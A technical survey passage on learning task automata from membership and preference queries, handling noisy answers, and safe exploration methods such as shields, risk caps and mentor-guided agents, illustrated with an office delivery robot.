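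In the first experiment, a robot had to visit a brown tile between a blue tile and a yellow one. A standard version of L* needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. The new method used the same number of equivalence queries and more queries in total, but it needed fewer than 11 membership queries when each was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison. As the weight on membership queries doubled, the learner made about two additional comparisons for each membership query it avoided. In a second experiment, on learning how closely a car may pass other vehicles and how long its user will wait, it made about 2.4.

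The most detailed results are for the Tomita languages, a standard test set of seven small automata over two symbols. The table shows averages over 20 trials, with each membership query weighted 8 and each preference query weighted 1. The weighted totals are calculated from these averages and leave out equivalence queries, because both methods used the same number.

| Language | Membership queries, used alone | Membership queries, with preferences | Preference queries | Total cost, membership alone | Total cost, with preferences |
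|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 29 | 28 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58 | 38 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 54 | 47 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

In language 4, which accepts any string without more than two zeros in a row, asking for preferences cut membership queries from 16.6 to 6.8 but required 84.3 comparisons. With the query weights the learner used, the weighted total was higher than with membership queries alone. The weighted total was also higher for languages 4 and 7 at all four weights tested (1, 2, 4 and 8). In language 5, preferences halved it.

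The exchange required more comparisons for larger automata. When the team extended language 4 so that its automaton grew from three states to six, the number of comparisons at a price of 8 rose from 34 to 219. For a 40-state automaton from another family, which checks whether a string's length is a multiple of some number, the learner needed only 11 membership queries and 31 comparisons. But it also needed about 23 equivalence queries, and Dupont and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a user to answer even one.

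All of these answers came from programs that knew the target automaton. In the robot task, the program ranked successful traces above failed ones, ordered them at random otherwise, and declared about a tenth of the pairs incomparable. For the Tomita languages, a handwritten ranking revealed far more about the automaton. Of two failing strings, for example, the program preferred the one that took longer to reach a state from which success was impossible. A person who doesn't know the automaton couldn't apply such a rule. The experiments therefore show how the two types of query trade off against each other, but not how many questions a person would have to answer or how long that would take.

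### Reward machines from comparisons alone

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, replace every membership query with comparisons. Their method, REMAP, adapts L* to learn machines with several reward levels. The learner fills a table as L* does, but each cell holds an unknown instead of an answer:

1. The learner asks the teacher to compare traces. If two are equally good, it treats their unknowns as the same. Otherwise it records which is larger.
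2. After this merging, the table contains at most as many different unknowns as there are reward levels, and the learner can match rows as L* does.
3. A solver finds reward values that satisfy all the recorded inequalities, and the learner proposes the resulting machine.
4. If the machine is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample with its correct reward. This fixes the value of every cell that shares the counterexample's unknown.

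In the office, if a teacher says that mco and cmo are equally good, the learner knows that both succeed or both fail, so once it knows the reward for one, it knows the reward for the other.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that the method finds the smallest correct machine with a polynomial number of queries. If nobody can answer equivalence queries, the learner can check its proposals on random samples instead. The resulting machine is then probably approximately correct, meaning it is very likely to be wrong on only a small share of traces. They tested the method on reward machines for two reinforcement learning domains, with teachers who always answered consistently.

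This consistency requires the teacher to rate two traces as equal exactly when they earn the same reward, so even a manager who dislikes one failed delivery more than another violates it. A learner that can rely on this consistency gets more information from each comparison, including the full 1.5 bits from comparing co with mo.

Hsiung and colleagues also suggest getting comparisons without asking anyone. Given recordings of many drivers avoiding debris on a road, a program could rank manoeuvres by how often drivers chose them. This would take little effort, but it would measure what drivers usually do, which isn't necessarily what they or their passengers want.

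### Starting from a description in words

A person may find it easier to describe a task than to judge dozens of traces. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes between users who state a rule, as a formula, in structured English or through a graphical interface, and learners that infer the rule from good and bad examples. It reports growing interest in using large language models to translate ordinary language into temporal logic, including work that guarantees the translation is correct.

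A correct translation doesn't remove the ambiguity of the sentence. "Bring me coffee and the mail" could mean A or B, and the speaker may not have thought about the order. A learner could ask a language model for several readings of the sentence, turn each into an automaton and use them as its committee. It would then need to ask only about mco. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, by Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, also combines language with examples. *nl2spec* (2023), which cites that paper, uses language models for interactive translation.

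A language model could also answer the robot's questions in the manager's place. Its answers would be predictions of what the manager wants, so the robot would have to compare some of them with the manager's own answers to estimate how often they are wrong.

### When answers are wrong

If the manager is wrong one time in ten, the evenly split question about mco provides 0.53 bits instead of 1. Treating every answer as correct is a bigger danger. An agent that deletes candidates after each answer is left with one of the four office automata after two questions, but there is a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.9²) that it has deleted the true one. With the 11 membership queries that L* needed in the tile task, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 69 percent.

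Mixing in preference queries lowers the chance of any mistake only if people make far fewer mistakes with them than with membership queries. In language 4, 84.3 comparisons replaced 9.8 membership queries. If people get one membership query in ten wrong, they would have to get fewer than about one comparison in 80 wrong for the mixture to help. In language 5, fewer than about one in 12 would be enough. These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because some wrong comparisons eliminate no candidate.

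The agent can treat the manager's answers like noisy outcomes and adjust the candidates' weights instead of deleting any. Suppose the manager says yes to mco and no to co. An agent that deletes candidates would now be certain of B, while one that adjusts weights gives B a probability of 75 percent and the others about 8 percent each. The second agent's most informative next question is mco again. If the manager repeats both answers, B reaches 96 percent after four questions. If C is true, three questions can be enough, because a yes to mco and two yeses to co raise C to 98.5 percent.

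The agent can also repeat each question until two answers agree. This takes 2.2 answers per question on average and reduces the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. Identifying one of the four automata then takes 4.4 answers on average, and the agent deletes the true automaton 5.5 percent of the time. In this small example, repeating questions works almost as well as weighting, and the agent doesn't need to know the error rate.

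Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent. A manager who misreads "mco" as "coffee and mail in the usual order" will misread it every time. Repeating the question then gets the same wrong answer, and an agent that uses weights becomes more certain of it, with odds of 729 to 1 after three replies. Asking about the same difference in another way is safer. For example, the trace mcco, with a second coffee before the office, splits the four candidates exactly as mco does. Showing the manager a performance or asking a second person could also help.

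**Withdrawing contradictory answers.** Ameesh Shah and colleagues' learner treats every answer as true until no automaton fits them all. The solver then identifies a set of answers that can't all be true, and the learner drops them. It can sometimes find a contradiction from comparisons alone, for example when a person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In tests on Tomita language 6 with simulated mistakes, the learner needed more questions as the error rate rose, partly because it had to collect dropped information again.

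A wrong answer often contradicts no other evidence. Suppose A is true and the manager wrongly says yes to mco and then correctly says no to co. Only B is left, so the agent stops without discovering the mistake. A learner that can add states to its automaton may also treat a wrong answer as an extra rule. Ameesh Shah and colleagues therefore suggest finishing with some redundant questions.

Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, compared repeating tests with a method that can withdraw answers. Their learners tested models of real systems with between 4 and 66 states, and a simulated fault sometimes changed a symbol in the input or output. The usual remedy is to repeat every test several times and take the majority answer, but the learner can't recover if that answer is wrong. The new method stores all test results outside the learner. When a new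 result contradicts an old one, the method keeps the newer result and restarts the learner from the stored data, so it doesn't have to repeat the other tests.

In more than 18,000 experiments, the new method found the correct automaton in 95.5 percent of runs, compared with 79.5 percent for majority voting alone. The advantage came largely from needing fewer repetitions, although the new method still repeated each test at least five times. It is unclear how much noise the method can handle, because Ferreira and colleagues describe the highest noise level as a probability of 0.1 per symbol but label it as 0.1 percent in their results. A 20-symbol test would be free of errors 12 percent of the time at the first level and 98 percent of the time at the second. Repeating a question five or more times may be reasonable when a program answers, but few people would tolerate it.

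When rewards are noisy, an agent that runs episodes instead of asking a person faces a similar choice between repeating episodes to average out the noise and modelling it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* presents a baseline that replays each trace and averages its rewards, and a method that needs no replays. The second method assumes that each reward lies within a known distance of its true average, and searches for the smallest machine that fits all the observed rewards within that distance. It updates its estimates of the averages as more rewards come in.

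In a mining task, gold was worth between 0.8 and 1.2 points and platinum between 0.9 and 1.3. The new method reached an optimal policy sooner than the baseline, which replayed each problem trace 20 times. In a farming task, the same trace rarely occurred twice, so the baseline got stuck trying to collect five samples. Both methods did equally well without noise.

This method doesn't work for success signals that are sometimes reversed. Its guarantee requires that the payments from two rewards with different averages can't all fit within the same margin. In the mining task, a payment below 0.9 can come only from gold and one above 1.2 only from platinum. But if a success pays 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, and a failure does the opposite, success and failure produce the same two values. The agent can tell them apart only by how often each value occurs, so it has to repeat the trace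 or use weights.

Running an episode also exposes the robot to detector errors, which asking about a described trace avoids. If the robot runs cmo successfully but its detector misses the coffee, it records a success for mo, which eliminates A, B and C and leaves only D. If it asks the manager about cmo instead, the answer doesn't depend on the detector. The robot still needs reliable detectors to carry out the task afterwards. In the experiments of Verginis and colleagues, an agent that kept revising its beliefs about where events occur learned faster than one that kept its initial beliefs.

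## Can the most informative episode be a dangerous one?

So far, a badly chosen episode has led to extra steps and a missed reward, but some orderings can do lasting damage. Suppose the coffee machine may splash and soak any mail already in the robot's tray. The penalty for soaked mail is 100 points, and the agent assigns a 5 percent probability to this happening if it picks up the mail first. This adds an expected loss of 5 points to running mco. On the original map, mco already gave up 10 points compared with cmo, so it now gives up 15.

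Choosing by disagreement leads the agent towards dangerous episodes. Consistent candidates can disagree only about traces the agent hasn't run, such as a forbidden ordering it has never tried. Unless someone has told the agent about that ordering, some candidates allow it and others don't, so it scores well. An agent that looks for disagreement therefore plans to fetch the mail first, which an ε-greedy agent would rarely do by chance.

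The danger can even raise a trace's score. Suppose each of the four office candidates has two versions. In one, with probability 5 percent, carrying the mail first ruins it and ends the episode. In the other, with probability 95 percent, it does no harm. The trace mco then has three possible outcomes: damage, success and failure, with probabilities 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475. The danger raises the expected information gain from 1 bit to 1.24 bits because damage counts as one more outcome that separates candidates.

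Refusing to run mco also has a drawback, because a robot that never takes mail to the coffee machine can't use its own episodes to distinguish A ("coffee, then mail") from B ("both, either order"). The traces co and mo fail under both, and cmo succeeds under both. A and B disagree only on traces in which every mail pickup comes before every coffee pickup, such as mco and mmco, and all of these risk the damage.

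On the original map, that is not a problem, because cmo is a best plan under both. But suppose a second door to the mail room shortens mco to 7 steps, and only A and B remain, equally likely. Whether a test is worthwhile then depends on what the 5 percent refers to.

| What the 5 percent describes | Points given up by the first mco | Benefit per later episode | Later episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
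| Whether this machine splashes at all | 10 | 2.375 | 5 |
| How often it splashes | 10 | 0 | never pays |

If the machine either always splashes or never does, one dry run shows that it never does, and the robot can use the short route from then on if B is true. If it splashes on one trip in twenty, mco earns 13 points under B minus an expected loss of 5, which leaves the same 8 points as cmo, so knowing that B is true wouldn't help.

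### Prohibitions that someone has written down

If the owner knows that mail must not go to the coffee machine, the agent can add this prohibition to every candidate as a transition into a failure state. A learner that uses a solver can impose it during the search, and the formula that Shehab and colleagues give their solver includes an optional constraint for such prior knowledge. All candidates then predict the same failure for mco, so disagreement gives the agent no reason to aim for that trace. The agent can no longer distinguish A from B, but the difference now concerns only traces that the robot may not run.

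The robot can still produce a forbidden trace by accident, for example by slipping onto the coffee machine while carrying mail. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) guard against this with a shield, a program that checks every action before the agent takes it.

1. Someone writes the safety rule as an automaton with safe and unsafe states.
2. Someone also writes an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment that covers everything the real environment might do in response to each action.
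3. A program combines the two into a game. The environment picks the next observation, and the agent picks the next action.
4. The program finds the winning positions, those from which the agent can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.
5. During learning, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another winning position.

The fourth step makes the shield plan ahead. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve can close again. In the office, a shield would keep the robot away from the coffee machine while it carries mail, and would also block any move that could take the robot there if it slipped.

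A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. If the shield replaces actions, the trace may differ from the one the agent planned, so the agent has to record what actually happened.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. In the grid worlds, only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, and each shield took at most 2 seconds to compute. In the driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield enforced the safety rules without changing the agent's performance. In the water tank, shielded learners found an optimal policy much sooner than unshielded ones.

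A shield also provably interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation. But if the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, the shield no longer guarantees safety.

An agent behind a shield can still choose episodes by disagreement. It adds the state of the safety automaton to the product of the map and the candidates, and searches only the moves that the shield allows.

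### Letting any candidate veto an episode

If nobody has written down the prohibition, the agent can act only where every remaining candidate predicts no harm. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar rule to uncertainty about the environment's dynamics. Their agent keeps a finite set of sampled models and accepts only behaviour that meets the safety constraints in all of them. This approximates a worst-case calculation over every possible model, which would be intractable. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the agent is safe throughout learning with high probability, and they report safe exploration in simulation and on a real robot.

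For task automata, each candidate would have a damage state, and the search for distinguishing traces would discard any move that puts any candidate in that state. The robot could still run co and mo, where the candidates disagree about success but none predicts damage. It could not run mco while any candidate predicted soaked mail, and this ban would be permanent because only episodes such as mco could show that candidate to be wrong.

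The rule becomes useless if the learner puts no limit on the size of the automata it considers. For every trace that the robot hasn't run, some consistent automaton predicts damage, so the robot could only repeat old episodes. A small committee gives the robot more freedom but less protection, because it can miss a prohibition that only a few automata in the version space contain.

### Limits on the amount of risk

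Another approach is to accept some risk and give damage a very large penalty. The agent may then become too cautious or not cautious enough. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, warn that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in a poor policy, because it stops exploring risky areas where the rewards are high. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, an unshielded learner with a large penalty never reached the maximum reward.

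The agent can instead maximise expected information gain subject to a cap on expected harm. Safe reinforcement learning often uses this form of constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), for example, starts from a standard problem in which the agent maximises reward while its expected total cost stays below a threshold d. With an expected harm of 5 points, mco exceeds a cap of 2. A policy that runs mco 40 percent of the time and co otherwise stays within the cap, but it still soaks the mail in 2 percent of episodes.

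Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) object in *RECREG* that such constraints hold only in expectation, which is often inappropriate where safety is critical. They limit the probability of ever breaking the rule to a chosen level ε. Their agent learns a task policy that pursues reward and a backup policy that minimises the chance of a violation. Both work on the product of the environment and an automaton that recognises forbidden traces. At step t, the agent takes the task policy's action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a small budget ε_t. Otherwise it follows the backup policy. The guarantee requires the budgets for all steps to add up to no more than ε and the backup policy to be safe enough from the start.

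The simplest way to limit risk in an episode of T steps is to allow ε/T per step, but this can block episodes that meet the total limit. Suppose the owner accepts a 10 percent risk in an episode of 20 steps, which allows 0.5 percent per step. If the machine splashes on one trip in twenty, the step at which the coffee pours carries the episode's entire 5 percent risk of mco. The agent would refuse that step, although the episode is within the owner's limit.

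RECREG has versions for agents that know the environment's transition probabilities, estimate them from data, or learn the risk without a model. Only the version with known probabilities guarantees safety from the start of training. Goodall and Belardinelli report that results in small environments matched their theory, and that a version for larger problems reduced violations compared with similar methods.

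Limiting the risk of each episode doesn't limit the total risk of a long series of tests. If an agent runs 20 different traces that each have an independent 5 percent chance of damage, the chance of at least one accident is 64 percent. The agent therefore also needs a limit on the total risk of the series, and once it reaches that limit, it has to leave some disagreements unresolved.

### Shields that improve with experience

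A shield can also start from a rough model of the environment and become more precise as the agent collects data. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) test this in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. It keeps an interval for each probability and recomputes the shield from these intervals, by default every 1,000 episodes. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 percent and the owner accepts up to 20 percent. A robust shield assumes the risk is 30 percent and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes it is 10 percent and allows it.

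Brorholt and colleagues found that a robust shield can block its own improvement. It can't distinguish an action that the data show to be risky from one that the agent has hardly tried, so it keeps the agent from collecting the data needed to tell them apart. The trace mco would pose the same problem until the robot runs it.

They solve this by letting exploration ignore the shield. The agent takes a random action 5 percent of the time, chosen from all available actions. When they restricted these random actions to the ones the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new, and in two of the five test environments it missed better routes. Unshielded random actions can cause accidents, so this solution suits agents that can survive an occasional one.

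The researchers compared 21 configurations, running each 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations as a shield computed from the true probabilities. Caution did not always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft simulation, the robust shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route it had found, even where a safer one might have existed.

How many steps the shield looked ahead had a large effect in two of the environments. In crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk at each step, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In gravity, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into the well.

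| Steps looked ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A short horizon is a particular problem for rules about order, because an early event may do harm only much later. Picking up the mail, for example, does no damage until the robot reaches the coffee machine. A shield that looks too few steps ahead would let the robot pick up the mail and react only near the machine, when a slip may already be hard to avoid.

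### Asking or simulating instead of running

The agent can avoid the risk by asking a person about the trace. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method in which the agent asks about behaviour it has only imagined.

1. The agent acts at random in a training environment and learns a model that predicts how the environment responds.
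2. It uses the model to compose artificial trajectories. Some are those on which several learned reward models disagree most. Others have the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, or the least similarity to trajectories the user has already judged.
3. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the agent retrains its reward models.
4. When the user is satisfied with the reward models, the agent uses them to plan its behaviour.

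Trajectories with a high predicted reward are useful because they let the user see behaviour that the models may wrongly rate as good. Those with a low predicted reward supply examples of unsafe states, which would otherwise be rare in the data.

In a simulated navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It trained from the corner near the goal, but its test started in the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST, which asks the user about imagined behaviour, learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any while it learned the rewards, and the final agent never entered the trap. Baselines that asked only about behaviour they had performed recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. Reddy and colleagues call the baselines' failure unsurprising, because they had placed the trap where an agent in training would rarely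 go. A program simulated the user, and the results come from three random seeds. The experiment therefore shows that asking about imagined behaviour can help, but not how much it would help in an ordinary task.

The method still has one dangerous stage, because the agent acts at random to train the model and may enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues point out that the agent can reuse the model for many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the random behaviour. The office robot can skip this stage if it already has a map.

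By asking the manager about mco, the robot learns whether the manager counts it as success. But the manager may not know whether the machine splashes. The robot should therefore ask about success and damage separately, and the person who knows the task may not be the best one to ask about damage. If the manager says that B is right but nobody knows whether the machine splashes, the robot has distinguished A from B without any risk but still can't tell whether the short route is safe.

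A simulator can show that mail gets soaked if its designer modelled the splashing, and the robot can repeat the accident there as often as needed. But the simulator can't show whether mco counts as success unless someone has programmed the task rule into it, and then the agent would have no automaton left to learn. The agent can therefore use a simulator to test for damage and ask a person to judge success.

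### Do agents that keep exploring always come to harm?

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that the answer is almost yes for a large class of agents. Their agents live one life without resets, receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and can't rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. Even an agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, since no higher reward is possible there.

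The argument also needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

1. Take any course of action and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries the course in that situation only n times.
2. Imagine a second environment that has been identical to the true one so far, except that the next try would bring maximal reward forever.
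3. Since the agent never makes that try, it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it keeps missing the best option, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every course of action in every such situation infinitely often.
5. If one of these courses destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

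So the agent either destroys itself or reaches a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act. They concede that the label wouldn't suit a chess program. Two of the asymptotically optimal agents they discuss, BayesExp and Inq, use expected information gain to decide when to explore.

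The argument doesn't apply to an agent with four candidate automata, because without noise it runs out of disagreements after at most three tests. It can stop there only because it ruled out all other automata in advance. An agent has no such stopping point if it allows automata of any size and keeps testing as long as any candidates disagree. For every trace it hasn't run, some larger automaton predicts a reward, so it would eventually try every attainable ordering, including the harmful ones.

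An agent can also avoid this problem by weighing the value of information against the reward it gives up to get it. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The alternative gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after that, but the date may never come. If the agent tries the alternative at step 100 and gets nothing, it believes with probability 102/103 that the date will never come. One more try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It gives up asymptotic optimality, because it may miss a better action forever.

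Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, it hands control to the mentor with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain from watching the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. If its initial set of models includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and it gives little weight to the distant future, the probability of handing over control falls to zero because there is only a finite amount to learn. Under the same conditions, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor in the long run.

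In an experiment, Mentee acted in a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20 percent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

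The mentor only needs to avoid danger, not recognise it. An office manager who always fetches coffee first, out of habit, would keep the robot from soaking the mail while the manager was in control, but the robot would then learn nothing about mco. Cohen and colleagues also stress that Mentee's safety applies only to its exploration. Suppose the second door is open and the robot assigns a probability of 80 percent to B and 20 percent to A. Then mco earns an expected 0.8 × 13 − 0.2 × 7 = 9 points, compared with 8 for cmo. If none of the robot's models includes the splashing, it would run mco without asking anyone, because mco looks best.

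### When no candidate contains the prohibition

Suppose the machine does splash, but neither the agent nor its designers have thought of it. None of the candidates A, B, C ("coffee only") and D ("mail last") has a damage state. They still disagree about whether mco succeeds, so mco remains the most informative episode.

| Remedy | What the robot does about mco |
|---|---|
| Known prohibitions in every candidate | Runs it, because nobody listed this one |
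| Veto by any candidate | Runs it, because all four predict no damage |
| Cap on expected harm | Runs it, because the estimated harm is zero |
| Shield | Runs it, because the safety automaton has no rule against it |
| Asking a person | Asks about it, and avoids it if the person knows about the splashing and mentions it |
| Simulator | Runs it in simulation, which shows the damage only if the simulator models splashing |
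| Mentor | Avoids it while the mentor is in control, if the mentor never carries mail first, but may run it on its own |

The first four remedies fail because the agent calculates the risk from a list of dangers that omits the real one. Keeping more candidates helps only if one of them happens to contain the prohibition. The other three remedies can work because they bring in information from outside the committee.

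The agent can also treat novelty as a risk. If it assumes a 1 percent chance of unlisted damage for every trace it hasn't run, mco has an expected harm of 1 point even when no candidate predicts harm. A cap on the total risk then limits the number of new traces the robot may try. The 1 percent estimate has to come from experience with similar robots or from the owner's judgement, because the committee can't supply it.

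Demonstrations can reveal a prohibition that nobody has stated. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train an agent on safe demonstrations. The agent can observe the rewards but not the constraints or the cost of breaking them. Their method scores each action by its expected reward and by how safe the resulting states seem, so that the agent stays close to the demonstrations without becoming too conservative.

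In the office with the second door, the manager may still fetch the coffee first, although the other order is five steps shorter. That would be evidence for A or for an unstated prohibition, and the robot should avoid mco in either case. The manager may also be following a habit, in which case avoiding mco loses the robot 5 points per delivery. But if the machine always splashes, wrongly treating the manager's choice as a habit and following mco once loses 100 points, as much as 20 deliveries by the longer route.
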